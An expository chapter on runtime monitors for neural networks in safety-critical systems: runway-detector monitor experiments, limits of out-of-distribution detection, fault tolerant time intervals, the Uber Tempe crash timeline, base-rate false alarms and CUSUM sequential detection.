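Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network may not learn it from the few training pictures that show it. The network may also fail to learn another sign because of the way its developers tuned the training. For the landing aid, the cases look like this:

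| Input | In the operating domain? | Like the training data? | Is the network right? | Monitor that should reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary runway on a clear day | yes | yes | yes | none |
| A runway in snow, when the domain is clear air | no | no | perhaps | operating-domain |
| A runway with a pale surface that no training picture showed | yes | no | perhaps | out-of-distribution |
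| An ordinary-looking scene in which the network picks the wrong strip | yes | yes | no | out-of-model-scope |

The motorway belongs in the third row if the designers meant the aid to work on wet nights, because too few of the training pictures showed such nights.

The edge of a training distribution is much vaguer than an operating domain, which people can write down at least roughly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test pictures in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38. The pictures do not obviously stop resembling the training data at any step.

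The model scope, a term that Guérin and colleagues introduced, has an exact definition, but a monitor could apply it perfectly only if it had the right answer to every input, which would make the network unnecessary. Practical out-of-model-scope monitors therefore look for signs of error in what the network computes.

### A monitor of each kind for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a small network, much like the landing aid, that draws a box round the runway in a picture taken on approach. They discarded 36 per cent of their 12,212 synthetic training images because these lay outside the operating domain they had defined. They then trained the network on images of 22 runways and tuned it on images of five others.

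The operating domain requires that the runway has standard markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing hides the runway, and it is daylight with clear weather. The monitor checks only whether the aircraft is inside the cone, which is defined by limits on six numbers. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within set ranges for sideways position, roll, pitch and yaw. If any number is out of range, the monitor rejects the image. On a real aircraft, satellite navigation and motion sensors would supply the numbers. Engineers can verify and certify the monitor like any other set of range limits.

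The out-of-distribution monitor measures four properties of the picture, without using the network: its brightness, the saturation of its colours, its entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and the number of edges in it. Dario and colleagues measured the same properties in every training image, fitted a curve to each property's values, and marked off the extremes, for example the outer 1 per cent. The monitor rejects a picture if any of the four falls in an extreme.

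The out-of-model-scope monitor uses the values from the network's last layer before the output. The researchers recorded these values for every runway the network found correctly in the training images, grouped similar records, and drew a box around each group from its lowest to its highest value in each dimension. A new detection passes if its values fall inside one of the boxes.

A simplified example, in which each detection has two numbers, shows why the groups matter. Suppose that in one group of correct detections the first number is between 2 and 5 and the second is between 1 and 3, while in another group the first is between 7 and 9 and the second is between 6 and 8. The monitor rejects a new detection with the numbers 4 and 7 because it is outside both groups' boxes. A single box around all the correct detections would have accepted it, even though none of them combined such values.

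### Operating conditions that are hard to observe

The operating-domain monitor could not check for fog because the images had no weather data. This problem is common. Other sensors measure an aircraft's position, but a system may have to recognise fog or a closed road from its own cameras, using the same kind of learned component that the monitor is meant to protect.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, where workers and equipment were present, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in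 all five areas where it had allowed them, which Aguilar Prieto lists in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall after cars drove past ramp closure signs. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps, but the problem persisted. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

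These reports do not establish whether the cars failed to detect the signs and barriers or detected them and drove on. In either case, the rule that a car must not enter a closed road was easy to state, and the difficulty was in recognising the closure and acting on it. A monitor could use the road authority's list of planned closures as an independent source, like the airfield database for the landing aid, but the list would not include a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago.

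### What the three monitors caught

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the network. They counted an output as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. A box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two covered, so some of the errors were runways that the network had found but outlined loosely. By this strict standard, the network erred on 20.2 per cent of the images.

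They scored each monitor with three measures, all of them shares of the total number of images:

- *Safety gain* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the output.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the output anyway.

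The table gives their results per 1,000 images. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Monitors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Good outputs rejected (availability cost) | Alarms that are right | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Operating-domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% | 19.9% |
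| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% | 18.1% |
| Operating-domain and out-of-distribution | 74 | 127 | 275 | 21% | 19.5% |
| Operating-domain and out-of-model-scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 27% | 17.6% |
| Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope | 71 | 131 | 202 | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch just under half of the errors, but they also reject 311 of the 798 good outputs. About 24 per cent of their alarms are correct, and this share would be lower if the network made errors less often.

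The network is wrong on about 20 per cent of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right in about 20 per cent of its alarms. The operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors barely beat that. The out-of-model-scope monitor's alarms are right almost twice as often as random ones. It rejects 106 images in 1,000 and lowers the error rate among accepted outputs from 20.2 to 18.1 per cent. Using all three monitors together lowers that rate only a little further, to 17.7 per cent, but rejects 408 images in 1,000.

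When the monitors are combined, their separate gains nearly add up, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors deal with different threats. But the gains of three monitors that rejected images at random would nearly add up too. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two catches 23 more errors and rejects 108 more good outputs, so about 18 per cent of the extra alarms are right. The error rate among the images that the other two monitors had let through was the same, so on these images the out-of-distribution monitor did no better than random rejection.

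The operating-domain monitor should be judged more leniently, because its job is to keep the network out of conditions it was not designed for, and it does that job even when it rejects a correct output. Dario and colleagues kept all three monitors simple because they wanted to illustrate their scheme, not achieve the best possible performance. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

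### The test on damaged images

The out-of-distribution monitor made a larger difference when the pictures themselves deteriorated. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage to the test images, each at three levels of severity. The recorded positions of the aircraft stayed the same, so the operating-domain monitor could not detect the damage. These are some of the results, again per 1,000 images:

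| Damage | Errors by the network | Caught by the out-of-distribution monitor | Good outputs it rejected | Caught by the out-of-model-scope monitor | Good outputs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, small | 319 | 319 | 679 of 681 | 39 | 114 of 681 |
| Random noise, large | 816 | 816 | 184 of 184 | 47 | 85 of 184 |
| Excess brightness, large | 605 | 605 | 395 of 395 | 204 | 98 of 395 |
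| Fog, large | 293 | 281 | 666 of 707 | 80 | 90 of 707 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 386 | 60 | 134 of 614 | 62 | 108 of 614 |

When images were noisy or too bright, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error because it rejected almost every image. This is the right response to heavy noise, which made the network wrong on four in five images. But the network was right on more than two thirds of the images with light noise, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct outputs. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such image damage is rare in practice.

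Fog is less rare at airports, but rejecting foggy images is better justified. The operating domain requires clear weather, so these images fall outside it whether or not the network finds the runway. The operating-domain monitor had no data to check the weather, so the out-of-distribution monitor was in effect enforcing that requirement.

The medium frosted blur shows the opposite failure. The monitor caught 16 per cent of the errors and rejected 22 per cent of the good outputs, which is worse than chance. Presumably the blur removed details the network needed but left brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges. This kind of monitor can detect only changes in the properties its designers chose to measure.

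The out-of-model-scope monitor did worst under heavy noise, where it caught 47 of 816 errors, probably because it examines the numbers behind each runway the network reports. If the network reports no runway, the monitor has nothing to compare with its boxes. Such a monitor needs a separate check for missing detections. In the landing aid, for example, a program could raise an alarm if the satellite position puts a runway straight ahead and the network reports none.

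### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss

Much of the research on monitors for neural networks has focused on out-of-distribution detection and scored detectors by how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues argued that a good score can give a false sense of safety.

They demonstrated it by simulating a detector that never made a mistake, which they could do because they knew which pictures came from the familiar set and which they had added. They used three well-known collections of small pictures as familiar data and combined each with nine unfamiliar sets. Some unfamiliar sets showed kinds of object that the network had no label for. Others contained pictures that had been brightened, blurred or coarsened, or changed slightly to mislead the network. They tested each combination on two types of network, for a total of 54 tests.

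The perfect detector accepted every familiar picture, including those the network got wrong. The tests with new kinds of object were the most favourable to the detector, because a network with no label for an object is bound to misclassify it, but even there the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases. With altered pictures, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many pictures the network had classified correctly.

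Scores on unfamiliar data do not reliably show which real detector is best either. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that ranking them by errors caught gave a different order from ranking them by unfamiliar pictures caught. A detector that draws boxes round internal features, like the one in the runway study, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the usual test on unfamiliar pictures.

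They recommend scoring every monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs. Developers can do this with the data they already have, since they know the right answers for their test pictures. Scoring monitors this way also led to a small improvement in how to build them. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training pictures, and standard practice is to treat these as examples of normal operation. Leaving such pictures out when drawing the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were right.

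### The limit on learning what is unfamiliar

Better algorithms cannot remove every weakness of out-of-distribution detection. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar data in general without assumptions about those data. A problem is *learnable* in this sense if some method, given enough training examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector, whatever the data are.

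The training examples are all familiar, which causes a problem when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, the same blurred picture could show a runway, which is familiar, or a road, which is not. The best detector would accept that picture if roads were rare and reject it if they were common. The training data contain no information about how common roads are, so adding more data cannot settle the choice.

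Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For example, if each input is a single number and the training examples are a thousand numbers between 0 and 1, unfamiliar inputs might all lie above 1, or in the narrow gaps between the examples. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps misses the unfamiliar inputs in the second case, while one that rejects them also rejects new familiar inputs that fall there.

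Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make a detector learnable, even under a weaker definition of learning that sets no fixed limit on the number of examples. They also showed which additional assumptions help. For example, if every unfamiliar input is at least a certain distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept only inputs closer than that to a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will reject hardly any familiar ones.

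They suggest that detectors may work as well as they do in practice because real data have convenient properties of this kind. The assumption that data have these properties is weakest for the failures that matter most to the landing aid, because a picture of a lit motorway in the rain is much more like a picture of a runway than a picture of a frog is.

The theorems imply that a detector's reliability depends on an assumption about inputs that nobody has collected, and that the training data cannot confirm this assumption. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm", though the theorems do not prove that any particular detector is bad. They also apply only to detectors that learn from familiar data, so they do not cover checks such as a range limit on an aircraft's position.

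### Monitoring the safety property directly

Another approach predicts whether the system is about to break a stated safety rule, rather than checking whether the situation is familiar. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, motivate it with a standard exercise in which a small network balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed the strength of gravity and the length and mass of the pole. In many of these settings, the cart moved quite unlike anything in training, yet the network kept the pole up. An out-of-distribution monitor would have raised a false alarm in each of these cases.

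Their monitor needs a rule that someone can write in temporal logic, such as "the car stays at least 0.3 metres from every wall". At each step it works as follows:

1. A second network predicts the car's path over the next five steps from its last five.
2. The monitor finds the smallest margin along that path. If the car would come within 0.5 metres of a wall, the margin is 0.2 metres.
3. It compares this margin with a buffer that reflects how far recent predictions were too optimistic. If the buffer is 0.25 metres, the monitor raises an alarm, because the predicted margin is smaller.
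4. When the true margin becomes known, it adjusts the buffer.

The adjustment gives the monitor a statistical guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. Lin and colleagues allowed the error to exceed the buffer one time in ten. The monitor becomes more cautious each time this happens and relaxes by a ninth as much each time it doesn't, so in the long run the error exceeds the buffer one time in ten.

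This guarantee is an average over time and is weaker for short runs. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the buffer is certain to be large enough in at least 0.9 − 21/T of cases over a run of T steps. That is 79.5 per cent for 200 steps, the longest run in one of their tests. The cases where the buffer is too small can also cluster where a driver would most want the warning. The share of runs that stayed safe dropped suddenly in difficult places such as sharp corners.

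The tests used two simulated cars, and the monitor's task was to predict collisions. In one test, a model car navigated a corridor using 21 laser beams, five of which the researchers removed. A monitor that relied only on the predicted path caught 48 per cent of the collisions and raised almost no false alarms. The full method caught 94 per cent, on average 4.75 steps ahead out of a possible five, and 76 per cent of its alarms were correct. On a race track with up to five other cars, compared with one in training, it caught 98 per cent, and 59 per cent of its alarms were correct.

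Most of the improvement in the corridor came from retraining. The monitor saves the situations it predicted badly, and the researchers trained additional predictors on them. With the adjustable buffer but without this retraining, the monitor caught only 56 per cent of the violations. The detection rate for a car that loses five beams for the first time would be closer to that figure, because the retraining needs examples of the new condition.

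Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free knowledge of the map, the car's state and every obstacle. This makes the experiment cleaner by separating predicting danger from perceiving it, but the landing aid fails at perception. A monitor that knew exactly where the runways were would not mistake the motorway for one, and an aircraft carrying it would hardly need the aid.

### Monitoring what the network represents

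The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) interprets the guidance as identifying three targets for monitoring while a system runs: the model's input, its output, and its "situation representation", meaning its internal account of the scene. In the runway study, the operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors cover the input, and the boxes cover numbers computed just before the output.

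Valentin and colleagues consider the situation representation the least developed of the three, and they use a network's internal features as a stand-in for it. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in a picture. It divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no stated meaning, so the researchers searched for recurring combinations of them. They settled on 512 combinations, and eight at a time are enough to reproduce a patch's numbers fairly closely.

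They then separated features of the runway from features of the picture's style, using images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They counted a feature as content if it occurred about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it was concentrated in one or two. The content features they inspected responded to things like runway edges, threshold markings and the horizon. The part of the network that calculates the corners placed 82 per cent of its weight on content features. This kind of evidence partly answers the objection that internal numbers mean nothing for safety, but the labels depend on the choice of sources. If all four had shown only clear skies, a feature that responded to clear skies would have counted as content.

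The monitor built on these features rejects a picture by default, and each selected feature can only count towards accepting it. With 34 of the 512 features, 78 per cent of them content features, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen good picture higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not measure the rates of misses or false alarms, which depend on the threshold the engineers set.

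The researchers made the bad images in this test by cropping pictures so that all four corners of the runway lay outside the frame, which made the task impossible. The result shows that 34 features are enough to tell whether a runway is in view. It doesn't show that the monitor can detect a wrong answer when a runway is in view, or detect a road that resembles a runway.

Valentin and colleagues also call their method out-of-model-scope detection. Guérin and colleagues, and Dario and colleagues, count an input as in scope if the network's output is correct, whereas Valentin and colleagues count it as in scope if the network's internal features include the content on which its output relies. A wet motorway with bright, straight edges might well activate enough of those features to be in scope for Valentin and colleagues, even though it is out of scope under the other definition because the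 network outputs the wrong runway position.

The two definitions can also give different results on a real runway. Valentin and colleagues trained a second network without the general-purpose training on other images that the first had received. It placed 80 per cent of its weight on content features, almost the same as the first, but its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. From a typical distance, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres.

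## How quickly and how accurately a detector must work

Valentin and colleagues reported an AUROC score for their runway monitor, but AUROC does not measure how long after a mistake the alarm sounds. A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but raises true alarms later.

### The time a fault allows

Car makers work to an explicit time limit called the *fault tolerant time interval*. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, in defining it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Engineers measure the interval assuming that no safety mechanism acts. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) includes this condition when it adapts the term for other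 systems.

Detection time runs from the fault to the alarm, and reaction time runs from the alarm to the safe state. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the rule that connects them:

detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

Detection time includes any time the monitor spends confirming the fault, so a monitor that needs three bad readings in a row before it raises an alarm leaves less time to react.

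The length of the fault tolerant time interval is partly a matter of opinion. Jones and colleagues write that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. If a car drifts out of its lane, the hazard might begin when a wheel crosses the line or when another car is too close to avoid, and the choice could double the time available. Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019) write in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* that engineers following the standard must also divide the interval between detection and reaction, with very little guidance on how.

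### A budget for an automatic response

Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, studied a BMW design with two channels, each able to drive the car. If one channel fails, the system has 200 milliseconds to activate a working fallback. Here is one way to spend that time, with invented figures for the steps:

| Step | Time |
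|---|---|
| Wait for the next check, if the monitor checks every 20 ms | up to 20 ms |
| Two more bad readings, to confirm the fault | 40 ms |
| Message to the other channel | 20 ms |
| The other channel takes over steering and brakes | 70 ms |
| **Total** | **150 ms** |

This leaves 50 milliseconds to spare. If the engineers tried to reduce false alarms by requiring six bad readings instead of three, the total would rise to 210 milliseconds and the design would no longer be safe.

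Automatic responses can be slow. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) reports timings for an automatic defence against cyberattacks on vehicles. One step of the response, starting software in a new container (a self-contained package), took up to 1.71 seconds, more than eight times the whole BMW interval.

Some of the safety goals in the BMW design have an interval of zero, including the goal that the car must not leave its path in normal operation and hit something. No monitor can detect and react instantly, so engineers have to prevent such failures by design. A false alarm in a moving car can be as dangerous as a missed failure. The goal that the system must not switch itself off falsely also has an interval of zero, and it carries the strictest of the standard's integrity levels, the same level as the goal of switching to the fallback when something fails.

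### A budget for a human response

No driver can take over in 200 milliseconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took an average of 3.98 seconds (standard deviation 1.85) to make their first input after the car's request, and the slowest took 16.3 seconds.

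Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a barrier that closes its lane 300 metres ahead, and its software has failed to recognise the closure. The car will reach the barrier in 10 seconds. A driver who takes over needs, say, 3 seconds to change lane.

| | Average driver | Driver two standard deviations slower |
|---|---|---|
| From the alarm to the first input | 4.0 s | 7.7 s |
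| Changing lane | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| **Left for detection** | **3.0 s** | **none (0.7 s over)** |

The monitor has 3 seconds to detect that the car has missed the closure if the driver is average, but even an instant alarm would come too late for the slower driver. A time limit based on the average driver therefore leaves many drivers too little time to react, and the monitor cannot identify which kind of driver is in the car.

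A quick reaction is not necessarily a safe one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. In tests of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that requests to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane. The same study treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs, but that figure is an average, so some drivers need longer.

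The crew using the landing aid have about a minute, but the alarm must come early enough in that minute for them to climb away.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline of the car's data in its crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

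| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | a vehicle, not in the car's path | the car drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | an unknown object, standing still | no change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | a vehicle and an unknown object by turns, not in the car's path | no change |
| 2.6 | a bicycle, not in the car's path | no change |
| 1.5 | an unknown object, partly in the car's path | the system planned to steer round it |
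| 1.2 | a bicycle, fully in the car's path | the system recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for a second |
| 0.2 | a bicycle, fully in the car's path | an alert sounded and the system began a plan to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | the operator turned the wheel |

The sensors had detected her in good time. But the designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and had to start working out again where she was going.

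Of the 5.6 seconds available, the system took 4.4 to recognise an imminent collision and then delayed braking for another second, which left 0.2 seconds to respond. If the brakes had taken full effect at once, the car could have stopped before reaching the woman by starting to brake at the system's maximum rate about 1.5 seconds before impact. The system recognised the emergency 0.3 seconds after that point.

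Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second suppression because false alarms would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path while the operator took control, but it did not alert her when the second began. The system did not brake hard after the second ended because its designers allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

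The operator was the main safeguard, but she looked down towards her phone from 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less serious. Uber had also switched off the car maker's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its classification changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). If that is right, the car could have braked well within the time limit using the same sensors, and the delay came from how the software interpreted their data.

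### Rare failures and false alarms

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, though its remedy was unreasonable. When failures are rare, almost all of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector seems accurate.

Suppose an AI system carries out a million actions a day, of which ten are bad. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones will raise about 10 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is right. This happens even if the detector is as accurate as it was in the laboratory, because there are 99,999 good actions for every bad one.

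Only a much lower false-alarm rate changes the picture:

| Good actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 91% |

Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would add one true alarm every ten days. The runway monitors described earlier rejected between 66 and 311 good outputs in every 1,000 images, a higher false-alarm rate than any in this table.

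Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how false alarms limit software that looks for intruders in computer networks. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring the *base rate*, or how often the thing it looks for occurs. Axelsson imagined a small office network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it instead raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

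He then compared published test results with the target of one in 100,000. Several detectors raised false alarms between ten and a thousand times too often. A few came close, mainly ones that looked for the known signatures of particular attacks. The results are 25 years old, but the arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

Rare failures also distort the usual scores. In the million-action example, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999 per cent of the time. Test sets usually contain far more failures than real use does, so the share of alarms that are correct is much higher in testing than it will be in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore warns that F1, a common score that combines this share with the detection rate, reveals little about how a monitor will perform in use.

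A false-alarm rate also means little unless it is clear what is being counted, such as single words or whole answers. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studied detectors that check a language model's output token by token, a token being a word or part of one. A typical answer in the study had about 120 tokens, each of which could set off a false alarm. To keep false alarms to one answer in 100, a detector could flag only about one good token in 10,000. A similar problem arises with AI agents that make many calls to other software. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor set to flag 5 per cent of harmless calls flagged 59 per cent of episodes at least once.

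### How people respond to frequent false alarms

People stop taking a detector's alarms seriously if most are false. Axelsson thought that a security officer who learned this about the alarms would soon ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. On this view, the share of alarms that are false matters more than the number of false alarms.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms people will tolerate in computer security, so he relied on research into people who supervise power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He took those studies to indicate that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. If that holds for AI systems too, the one-in-100,000 detector in the table is not good enough.

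One figure is unlikely to hold everywhere. A pilot can check a runway warning by looking out the window, and an abandoned landing costs a few minutes. An analyst may need an hour to decide whether an alarm about a program's behaviour is false, and will lose patience sooner. Burglars have long exploited false alarms. Axelsson cites advice from a 1948 source that an intruder should get past an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and will react more slowly if it goes off.

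Ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless, but acting on every one takes a lot of resources. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to both. Waiting makes sense if the fault persists, because later readings can then show whether the first alarm was right.

### Adding up evidence over time

*Sequential detection* is the theory of how long a monitor should collect readings before raising an alarm. Its best-known rule is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which the statistician Page published in 1954. The monitor gives each new reading a score, which is positive if the reading is more probable when something is wrong and negative if it is more probable when all is well. It adds the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

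Suppose the landing aid's monitor computes one distance residual a second, scaled so that it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the aid is working. A fault raises the average to 1. This is a small shift, and a working aid produces a residual above 1 about one time in six, so no single reading proves much. If the readings follow the normal distribution, the score for a reading *x* is the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, which comes to *x* − ½. The total after reading number *t* is therefore:

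*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − ½)

Here the threshold is 3, and the fault begins at the fifth reading:

| Reading | Residual | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 (fault) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7: alarm |

No residual reaches 2, so a limit of 2 on single readings would have missed the fault, but the total reveals it on the fifth faulty reading. Without the reset, the total would fall by half a point per reading while the aid was working. After 1,000 good readings it would be about −500, and a fault would take another 1,000 readings to bring it back to zero.

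A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that with a threshold of *h*, the average time between false alarms is at least e^*h* readings. To guarantee an average of at least 1,000 readings, *h* must be ln 1,000, or 6.9. Once the fault has begun, the total rises by half a point per reading on average, so it takes about 14 readings to reach the threshold. For a million readings between false alarms, *h* is 13.8 and the delay is about 28 readings. False alarms are then a thousand times rarer but the delay only doubles, because it grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

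The general formula, as Itkin gives it, is:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ evidence per reading

The evidence per reading is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the readings are with and without the fault. For a shift of *d* standard deviations it is *d*²/2, so faint faults take much longer to detect:

| Shift in the average | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 readings | Delay at one per million |
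|---|---|---|
| half a standard deviation | 55 readings | 111 readings |
| one standard deviation | 14 | 28 |
| two standard deviations | 3 or 4 | 7 |

These approximations improve as false alarms become rarer. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites the proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal on the standard measure, the worst-case average delay for a given time between false alarms. Raising an alarm whenever a single reading crosses a fixed limit is much slower. To keep false alarms to one per million readings, the limit would have to be 4.75 standard deviations above the normal average, and a fault that raises the average by one standard deviation would go undetected for about 11,500 readings on average.

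This formula connects accuracy to the time budget. The BMW design's monitor, in the example above, took 50 readings a second. At that speed, one false alarm per 1,000 readings means one every 20 seconds, which no driver would accept. One per million means one every five and a half hours, which is still too often, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation is already over half a second. The reaction takes 90 of the 200 milliseconds, which leaves time for five readings. To be detected in five readings on average, with one false alarm per million, a fault must shift the readings by about 2.4 standard deviations. If it shifts them less, the engineers must improve the sensor, speed up the reaction or accept more false alarms, because a better detection rule cannot make up the difference.

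### Delays in real detectors

The formula assumes that the designers know how readings behave with and without the fault, and that each reading adds new evidence. Both assumptions are often wrong. If a camera takes 50 pictures a second of the same wet road, the fiftieth picture adds little information to the first.

Itkin measured the difference for *hallucinations*, passages that a language model makes up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay under the formula was 1.3 tokens. A plain CUSUM, built on a poor statistical description of the readings, took 41 tokens. The best detectors, which learned the scores from examples, took 11 to 13. These figures cover only the hallucinations that the detectors caught, and at this setting every detector caught fewer than a third. Counting the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. A delay means little without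 the detection rate, because a detector can look quick by catching only the obvious failures.

The scores researchers usually report, such as AUROC, do not show how early a detector gives warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied a fault in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They marked the token where each loop began and trained *probes*, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. Probes on different layers of one model all had an AUROC above 0.96, but the best flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens just before the loop as the worst. A rule that fired only when the answer reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, even though it fired too late to give any warning.

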